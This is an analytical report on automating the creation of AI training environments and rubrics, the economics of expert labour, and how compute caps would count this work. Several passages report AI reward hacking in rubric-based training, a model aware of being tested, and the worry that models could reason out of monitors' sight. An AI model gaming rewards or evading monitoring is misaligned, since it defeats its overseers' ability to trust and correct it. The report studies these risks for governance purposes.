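Evidence from real projects is consistent with this difference. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares about 180,000 test files written by AI with 25,000 written by people. The AI tests covered a wider variety of unusual cases, scoring 0.62 against 0.32. But 11.6% of their assertions, the lines stating what the result should be, were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 1.5% in the human tests. The AI tests were also more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which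 telling agents to write tests, or not to, made no significant difference to how often they fixed the bug.

Models check answers better when they have a known solution to test against. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to strengthen weak test suites were defective and rejected even the correct patch. A developer can detect that defect automatically, as Reflection does, by running the tests on the correct patch. In the same audit, an automated loop that ran its repairs in a container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. This is what we would expect under the middle view, with cheap computation turning an existing human fix into a better verifier. Computation helps less with a task that nobody has solved yet.

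Rubrics are harder to automate, mainly because it is difficult to know what to ask for. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looks better, for example because it is longer or more neatly formatted. Judging models that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Rubrics written by people raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. The models were good at listing explicit instructions but missed unstated requirements. For instance, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest even if the request doesn't mention them. More computation helped when the judges had human rubrics, but with generated ones the gains quickly shrank.

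That is direct evidence against replacing this kind of judgment with compute, at least for the models in the study, which included small ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models may have closed some of the gap. Existing human work also helps models write rubrics. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote medical rubrics that lacked the detailed clinical criteria found in doctors' rubrics. Its rubrics came closest to the human ones when it was first given example rubrics that people had written for similar questions.

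Even a model that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a strong verifier. When leading AI models used the rubric to compare its answers with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the list didn't cover. The comparison without a rubric also relied on AI judgment, so it doesn't prove that doctors would agree.

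The best case for automation comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once, such as which evidence to accept and how to divide the points. Models then drafted reusable criteria for 200 types of task, and the experts screened those criteria. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values and writes the rubric, then Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and repeats every calculation. Because the two models come from different companies, they should be less likely to make the same mistakes. Ordinary code enforces fixed rules, such as giving more than half of the points to the results the question asks for. If the models can't produce a rubric that passes, the system calls in a person.

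On three finance benchmarks, scores from these rubrics tracked scores from expert rubrics as closely as the best competing method's scores did. The rubrics also contained more of the specific values the experts expected, and in-house analysts preferred them in a blind comparison. The models were stronger than those in *RubricBench* and also had expert guidance, so we can't tell which made the difference. Lee and colleagues used the rubrics to evaluate agents, not to train them, so their results don't show how well the rubrics would withstand a model learning to exploit them.

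The system removes most of the expert work on individual questions, but someone still has to set the standard. Lee and colleagues argue that financial institutions need different standards because they follow different compliance rules, use different private data and disagree about which facts are material. Each institution can write its guidance once and apply it to thousands of questions.

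## Is the human share of the work shrinking?

If models are taking over the work of making training data, experts should be getting a smaller share of what developers spend on it. Compute tends to get cheaper and expert time doesn't, so developers use more and more compute for each hour of expert work. If compute easily replaces experts, developers switch to it so heavily that the experts' share of spending falls. If the two are complements, developers need experts to make good use of the extra compute, and the experts' share rises.

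In the production function introduced earlier, a developer that gets the best data for its money divides its budget so that

spending on people / spending on compute = k × (price of expert work / price of compute)^(1 − σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and k is a constant. Suppose experts start with 5% of the spending, and compute then gets cheaper relative to their pay.

| Elasticity | Share at the start | Compute 10 times cheaper | Compute 100 times cheaper |
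|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 34% |

We can therefore learn about the elasticity from how the share changes, but not from the starting share. In this example, halving the expert work and leaving compute alone lowers data quality by about 3% at an elasticity of 2 and 5% at 0.5, a difference that a company would struggle to detect. Removing the experts entirely lowers quality by only 10% at an elasticity of 2, but reduces it to zero at 0.5. So a lab that spends 5% of its budget on experts might be able to do without them, or might be unable to train anything useful if it tried.

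### What can distort the test

The formula accounts for changes in pay only if the lab keeps buying the same kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. A few years ago, much of the work was ranking chatbot answers, which took less skill. If a lab replaces ten annotators at $20 an hour with one lawyer at $400, its spending on people doubles while the hours fall by 90%.

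Contractors also use AI, so some of the money that labs pay for human work buys computation. Mercor, which recruits experts to write tasks and verifiers, spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The comparison leaves out the pay of the people who write the tasks, because they are contractors rather than employees.

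Labs can also move work in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been doing "substantially more" of this. The spending then appears in the lab's payroll rather than in a vendor's revenue, even if the amount of human work stays the same.

Expansion into new fields is harder to correct for. A lab that decides to train its models on corporate law needs lawyers regardless of the price of compute, so its spending on people can jump for reasons unrelated to whether compute is replacing human work.

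### Mercor's revenue and the labs' budgets

The most detailed figures are Mercor's. The Information obtained them from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes them in Chinese. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months.

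Foody said in a talk to company founders that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter (Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*). That is equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time.

This number comes from a seller, but it is consistent with the accounts. If the second quarter made up at least half of the contractors' pay, they earned between $82 and $164 an hour on average. Foody's example of an expert's pay, $150 an hour, falls within that range.

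He says some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At ten hours per task, a single lab buying at that rate would use 1.5 million hours a quarter, or 60% of the total. So either very few labs buy on that scale or most of the tasks take much less than ten hours.

The figure for Chinese labs is weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes report that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. Forbes heard this from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labeling, with no separate amount for environments.

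Chinese labs could still provide a useful comparison, because export controls make advanced chips harder for them to get. If compute and experts are substitutes, labs with expensive compute should spend an unusually large share of their budgets on experts. If the two are complements, that share should be unusually small. Testing this would also require the labs' compute budgets.

| Figure | Amount | Who supplied it |
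|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | A financial document, through The Information |
| Mercor's expert hours, second quarter | 2.5 million | Mercor's chief executive |
| Six Chinese labs' yearly spending with US data firms | $500 million | Two entrepreneurs, citing executives at two of the labs |
| Anthropic's possible yearly spending on environments | over $1 billion | The Information, on the company's discussions in 2025 |
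| OpenAI's research compute in 2026 | $19 billion | A projection |

By June, Mercor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, so its sales to all model developers together were about a tenth of the $19 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on research compute. The true share for people could be higher, because Mercor has several large competitors, such as Surge AI and Scale AI, and labs employ their own environment builders. The $19 billion also includes a great deal of OpenAI research unrelated to environments. But it leaves out every other lab's compute, which could make the true share lower.

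Whether the share is rising depends on how quickly Mercor is growing, and the reported growth rate doesn't make sense as it stands. According to 茄子, revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 70% on a year earlier and exceeded the total for all of 2025. Both can be true only if Mercor's revenue fell by at least 30% between the first and second halves of 2025, although the company was expanding quickly. The numbers would fit if the 70% compares the first half of 2026 with the previous half-year, but that is a guess.

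OpenAI's projected research compute is roughly double its 2025 figure, so it matters whether Mercor's revenue grew by 70% in a year or in half a year. If it took a year, revenue fell by 15% relative to that compute, which is what we would expect if compute were replacing experts. If it took half a year and the pace continued, revenue would nearly triple in a year and gain about 45% relative to compute, which suggests that compute and experts are complements. The interviewer at the Sequoia event said that Mercor had doubled its annualized revenue in about four months, which supports the faster rate. But Mercor may be taking business from its competitors, so we can't tell from its growth alone what is happening across the industry.

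The human share of spending on a single training run can also differ greatly from the human share of a lab's whole budget. Foody described a run that used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute to raise a Chinese open model's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. If each task took an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, the tasks cost $2.7 million, and 84% of the total went to people. That share would fall if the lab reused the tasks for later models or if several labs used them. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to more than one customer, and each sale after the first brings in money without new expert hours.

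### How much of the building models now do

Foody divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. In a legal environment, the world is a collection of emails, contracts and messages about a deal, and the apps are working copies of programs such as Google Workspace. A lawyer from a large firm writes a scenario based on a real project and outlines the documents, down to the file sizes. Models help write the documents.

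The lawyer then sets a question, such as what one company's maximum liability to another is, and writes the rubric with help from an AI assistant that can explain where a trajectory went wrong. AI systems and people then check the scores of about ten trial attempts.

According to Foody, writing tasks and verifiers is the part that needs people most. He argues that a model asked to list its own mistakes might get half of them right, and that so much noise makes the rubric useless for training. The figure of half is only illustrative, and his company, Mercor, sells the human work he says is needed. *FinAutoRubric* also casts some doubt on his argument, because two leading models wrote usable finance rubrics from general guidance that experts had written once. However, nobody trained a model on those rubrics, so the result doesn't test his claim about training.

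He allows a few exceptions. In rare cases models can write the tasks for code, and in cybersecurity an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger model writes. If the last exception holds widely, only the company with the strongest model has to pay experts to teach a skill for the first time, and companies with weaker models can use compute to produce much of the same material.

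The leading labs publish more about AI research as a whole than about environment-building. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research into six phases, one of which covers building code and datasets. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. But over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

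In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Building environments probably involves both kinds of work, since reading rollouts for signs of trouble is a lot like monitoring a training run, and making a faithful copy of Slack is a difficult coding task.

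AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Neither company's figures measure the quality of environments. A code change counts as one change whether it adds an excellent payroll simulator or a useless copy, and an agent can complete a research task without producing anything that would improve a model.

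METR had access to much more internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

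METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. That is some evidence against a severe shortage of human-made environments, since one should have slowed Anthropic down. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where automatic verifiers work best and experts matter least. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown outsiders whether Anthropic was short of good tasks.

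### Why estimates of the elasticity diverge

A direct estimate of the elasticity would be better than inferring it from a vendor's revenue. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies, 2.58 and −0.10, come from reasoning much like the spending test. They looked at how compute per researcher changed as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large response means that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

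An invented example shows how the same company can produce both answers. If the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 10 while pay stays the same, and the company responds by using 380 times as many FLOP per researcher, the elasticity is log 380 / log 10, or 2.58.

Now suppose the company's largest model meanwhile takes 400 times as many FLOP to train, and a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as that model. Each experiment then needs 400 times the FLOP at a tenth of the price per FLOP, so it costs 40 times as much. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by only 5%. Since a fortyfold price increase had almost no effect on the mix of experiments and researchers, the elasticity is close to zero.

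Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the fall in the price of a FLOP is what matters. Otherwise, the company has had to do more just to stay where it was.

Estimating an elasticity for training data would raise the same problem. A lab could measure compute in FLOP or in rollouts, and rollouts keep getting longer. Foody expects training to move from tasks that would take a person up to ten hours to tasks that would take 100 or even 1,000. A lab might then use far more FLOP for each expert hour without making more attempts per task.

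Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead examined how much Anthropic could gain from faster coding in an extreme case. He assumed that the rest of a researcher's work was a strict bottleneck, with an elasticity of zero. One commenter on his essay gave the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could at most double their output.

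Mechanize's engineers leave most of the coding to agents and spend most of their week on the verifier. Suppose that checking the verifier once took a fifth of the time needed to build a task, and that AI now does everything else. Each engineer could build five times as many tasks, but faster coding agents couldn't raise output any further because all the remaining human work would be on verifiers. AI would be doing 80% of the original work, while human time would still limit the number of tasks. OpenAI similarly predicts that the parts of its researchers' work that are hardest to automate will take up more of their time and become the main bottlenecks.

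This is why the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of its share of spending. Mercor, for example, spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries. But if the expert contractors who write its tasks still receive two-thirds of revenue, Mercor must pay them more than it spends on inference, unless it is losing money heavily.

### A lasting need or a one-time purchase

Foody expects the growth in expert work to last. He argues that people are needed "almost definitionally" to judge work beyond a model's current ability, so demand moves to harder tasks as models improve. There are also many fields left to cover, since the United States has more than 800 occupations. Foody says an agent needs to know both how people in an occupation do a job and how a particular company wants it done. What a company wants changes whenever its policies do, so a lab couldn't buy that knowledge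 just once.

On the other reading, which andersonbcdefg gives, models absorb what experts teach and labs then stop paying for it. Foody's account of the industry's history fits both readings. In it, lawyers, doctors and bankers replaced low-skilled workers within a few years, which could mean that demand for human work rises with the models' abilities, or that labs will stop needing the professionals too.

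According to 茄子, Mercor expects startups and large companies outside AI to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and expects developers to account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. Developers could still spend more than they do now if Mercor grew fast enough. Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two-thirds now. Selling the same dataset to several customers could explain the drop without any expert losing work to a model.

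Mercor's largest recent acquisition is similarly ambiguous. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody as saying that a model can now learn almost any task that "can be clearly defined and scored", so environments have become the constraint. If so, models learn quickly once someone has specified the work, which fits the idea of a one-time purchase. But people still have to specify it, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers that run inside Deeptune's software.

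Hours within one field, tracked over several generations of models, would be more informative than total hours, which should grow under either reading while labs are still expanding into new fields. If labs need experts only temporarily, the hours needed for corporate law should rise and then fall, even as models keep getting better at it. If the need is lasting, the hours should stay high as the tasks get harder.

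Labs started with mathematics and programming, so any decline should appear there first. One person Barber and Denain interviewed thought demand for mathematics environments might already be shrinking. Demand for programming environments remained strong, but buyers were moving from bug fixes that only have to pass a set of tests toward environments that include the project tracker, the code editor and the rest of an engineer's working day. Models seem to have learned much of what experts could teach with the older tasks, and so far labs have responded by asking for harder ones.

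## Would a cap on training compute limit the making of environments?

Even if compute alone can produce good environments, a compute cap would reduce the number a developer can make only if producing them takes enough compute for the cap to matter. A cap can also limit how much a developer trains models on those environments, which usually takes far more compute than writing them.

### The FLOP in writing, testing and training

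A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate one token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token.) Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, because the computer has to process the token and then work out how to adjust each weight. The European Commission (2025) gives the same approximation in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models:

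C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 5 million tokens to write and debug one environment with one task. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 10^18 FLOP, so 10,000 environments take 10^22. The 5 million figure is an assumption, but reported costs suggest a similar or smaller number. OpenSWE's environments cost about $20 each, which would buy 1.3 million tokens at $15 per million, or 10 million at $2 per million. Agent World Model's cost 57 cents each, which would buy only 38,000 tokens at the higher price.

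The compute for training can be estimated from the figures Erdil and colleagues used to price a task, which were 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens, repeated in five runs. Generating each token and then training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter. One run uses about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per environment, and five runs use 1.3 × 10^20. Training on 10,000 environments therefore takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 130 times the compute needed to write them. These estimates are probably too low because they leave out the extra compute needed for very long contexts.

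The ratio is smaller for any one model, because the five runs include experiments and may involve several models. Under a per-model limit, one run would count as about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Testing an environment can also take more compute than writing it. If the developer measures each task's difficulty with 64 trial rollouts, the rollouts take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP. If only one candidate in four is good enough to keep, the developer spends about 3 × 10^19 FLOP for each environment kept, which is more than a single training run then uses on it. So most of the compute goes to running an agent for a long time, whether to test an environment or to train on it, and little goes to writing the code.

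A developer can also use a lot of compute by making very many tasks. AlphaProof's translator used about 100,000 TPU-days to produce its 80 million formal statements. If each chip did 10^14 useful operations a second, the total was about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but only about 10^16 per statement.

Published self-play runs are much smaller. Liu and colleagues trained SPADE, whose designer writes environments for its solver, for 400 steps with 24 environments each. They replaced the environments every four steps, which makes 2,400 in all. The solver played each one 64 times without a hint and 16 times with one. With 3 billion active parameters and an assumed 8,000 tokens per play, the run took

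2,400 × 80 × 8,000 × 8 × (3 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

Pretraining a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take over 10,000 times as much compute. Even Self-Guided Self-Play, with 7 billion parameters and 6 billion generated tokens, comes to only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Commercial runs are far larger. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. The Commission's guidelines also let developers estimate training compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At an assumed peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 30% utilization, Reflection's run used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap could therefore stop a run like Reflection's without affecting self-play at the scale of published research.

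### What current rules and proposals count

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Developers can exceed it, but they must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

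Developers have to count more than the final training run toward the 10^25 threshold. The Act's recitals mention pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the guidelines cover all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The OpenSWE project kept about 13,000 trajectories from 181,000 attempts. If its data were private, the compute for every attempt would count.

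The guidelines don't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, run purely diagnostic evaluations, run experiments that help only through what people learn from them, or train reward models. When one model learns from another's outputs, they also don't count the compute used to train the parent model.

The lists of what to count don't mention environments. The general rule suggests that a developer should count the compute a model uses to write a private environment, but other cases are open to argument. A set of 64 trial rollouts could be a diagnostic evaluation or part of preparing the data. A developer that rejects a whole batch of environments could call them discarded samples, which count, or a failed experiment, which doesn't. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the total. In the example above, writing the environments adds only 4% to the compute for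 a single training run, so a developer could leave it out and stay within that margin.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and imposes duties rather than a ban. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number.

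These thresholds may miss some of the strongest models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reader replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, although McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

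Proposed treaties go further and prohibit training above a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called this limit a moratorium threshold. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

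The table shows how many environments the 100-billion-parameter model could write and then train on once before reaching each threshold, if the whole compute allowance went to these two steps.

| Threshold | FLOP | Above it | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 380 |
| MIRI, post-training | 10^23 | Banned | 3,800 |
| MIRI, any training | 10^24 | Banned | 38,000 |
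| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Safety duties | 380,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety duties | 3.8 million |

The last three rows overstate the room under each cap, because pretraining uses part of the same allowance. Pretraining this model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU threshold. MIRI's post-training limit is easier to compare, since a developer could apply the whole amount to an existing model. Reflection's run would use about 80 times that limit.

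### Ways around the count

A finished environment is a set of files, which a developer can store, copy or buy with almost no computation. When a regulator counts a model's FLOP, it can include the compute used to make the files, or the compute used for the rollouts in which the model uses them.

Developers could build a large stock of environments before the cap takes effect. The guidelines' general rule seems to cover compute from earlier years, and a treaty could likewise count the compute originally used to make a model's environments toward that model's total. But that would add only 4% to the compute counted for the run in the example.

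A dated register of existing environments would do more. Developers would file a cryptographic hash of each environment, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and inspectors would check the hashes when a monitored run loads its environments. MIRI describes a similar whitelist for algorithms, which would limit monitored runs to methods that existed before the agreement. A register would keep new environments out of monitored runs, but developers could still use the old ones and would have a strong reason to build as many environments as possible before the deadline.

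A cap is harder to enforce on copied environments. Because the EU's rule exempts public synthetic data, a developer could publish its environments and then train on them without counting the compute used to make them. Regulators could close this gap by adding a standard amount of compute to a run's total for each environment it uses, whatever the source. Inspectors would then only need to count the environments a run loads, not trace their origins.

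Copied trajectories are a bigger problem, because a model can learn from them without doing any rollouts of its own. Suppose a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 13,000 trajectories of 50,000 tokens each. That takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, even if the model that produced the trajectories took 10^25 to train. To count this properly, regulators would have to add part of the original model's training compute to the new model's total. That would require honest records of where each trajectory came from, and a developer with stolen trajectories wouldn't keep them.

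Human work uses no FLOP, so a cap can't cover it by counting more compute. Regulators could instead require developers to report their spending on tasks and check the reports against vendors' accounts. That might work for large purchases from companies like Mercor, but it would be harder to track environment builders on a lab's own staff, whose salaries look like any other engineer's.

Tasks written by experts still need rollouts. Foody's example of training a model on corporate law used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute. At $2.50 per GPU-hour and the same chip speed as in the Reflection estimate, that buys roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice MIRI's post-training limit.

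The cap would have another gap if its rules treated inference as harmless. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A model that writes environments is doing inference, so a developer could make them on chips approved for ordinary use. The EU's approach to synthetic data would close this gap in the rules, because it counts the compute used to generate training material. But it would be hard to enforce, because a chip does much the same arithmetic when it writes an environment as when it answers a customer. Inspectors would have to sample the logs and match them to the environments that later appear in training.

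The agreement would also allow up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, enough compute to write all 10,000 environments in the example. Inference tends to use chips less efficiently, so the writing might take several weeks. Even so, a cluster that is nearly useless for training a banned model could produce a large stock of environments.

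Finally, developers could split the work among several companies. Ten suppliers could write 1,000 environments each, or one lab could buy the 50 billion tokens from another company for about $750,000 at $15 per million. The remedy is to make the lab that trains on the environments include its suppliers' compute in its own total, much as manufacturers include suppliers' emissions in a carbon footprint. If four labs buy the same environment, each should have to count all the compute used to make it, because dividing that compute by four would reward them for sharing. Auditors could compare suppliers' declarations with their cloud-computing bills.

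### What happens if the limit covers only text prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and on other measurements. Developers wouldn't cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

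Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which points out that pretraining loss, or perplexity on a logarithmic scale, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures behind the argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

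Kaplan expects such a limit would push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. The labs would then want more and better environments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

One reason is that Anthropic trains in thousands of environments, and intensive training can amplify bad behavior that a single flawed reward encourages. Kaplan also reports that misalignment scores for four recent Claude models fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger pretraining could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor.

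Kaplan's argument is about limits on loss, but a cap that counted only pretraining FLOP would create the same incentive. A cap on total training compute would at least include rollouts, but developers would still gain from better environments because they could get more out of each rollout. MIRI's separate limit on post-training addresses the shift to reinforcement learning most directly, because developers couldn't move the compute they save on pretraining into more rollouts.

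### A low cap, or rules for the environments themselves

The best argument for relying on a low cap is that chips are much easier to find than files. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development needs thousands of them. If inspectors can account for the chips and count the compute used for all rollouts toward the cap, they can limit agent training without knowing who wrote the environments.

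Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each long rollout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay suggests that the skills models learn this way are therefore narrow, so a lab would need to train them separately for many kinds of work. A developer with room for only 3,800 environments would have fewer than five for each of the more than 800 occupations in the United States. The cap would restrain agents much less if skills transferred well between occupations, but the evidence on that is mixed.

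How far a developer could make up for a cap by hiring experts depends on how easily expert work can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution). If the two are complements, a cap that covers the compute used on data also limits what the experts can add. If they are easy to substitute, a rich developer can offset the cap by hiring more experts, although this could be very expensive.

People who want additional rules reply that a fixed FLOP cap becomes less restrictive over time. Better data can raise performance without extra compute, as it did in He and colleagues' experiment. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. MIRI's agreement therefore also restricts research. MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that the algorithms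 and data available when the agreement begins aren't good enough to produce superintelligence below those thresholds.

Existing models make that gamble riskier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. They still support a limit on perplexity as a start, but think a lasting slowdown would need broader limits. They also warn that labs would keep making algorithmic progress that they couldn't use under the limit, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or they broke it. Similarly, a lab could spend the years of a compute cap building millions of environments and start training on them the day the cap ended.

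MIRI's restrictions on research could cover the development of better environments, but a general ban on making environments would be hard to justify. Safety researchers use the same kind of software to test whether an agent will cheat, break out of its container or help with a cyberattack. Ordinary companies also build simulated shops and test databases for their own engineers. A regulator could avoid interfering with most of this work by restricting only which environments people may use to train large models.

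According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding measures of what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The added measures would reflect the effect of better environments, however a lab obtained them. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's. MIRI objects to relying on capability tests because developers can run them only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist.

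Inspecting environments at the training site would let regulators see, before a run begins, what the model will practice. They couldn't tell from a FLOP count whether the tasks were bookkeeping or designing better AI models. Inspectors would need the expertise to recognize dangerous tasks, and labs would have to let them see material they currently treat as a trade secret.
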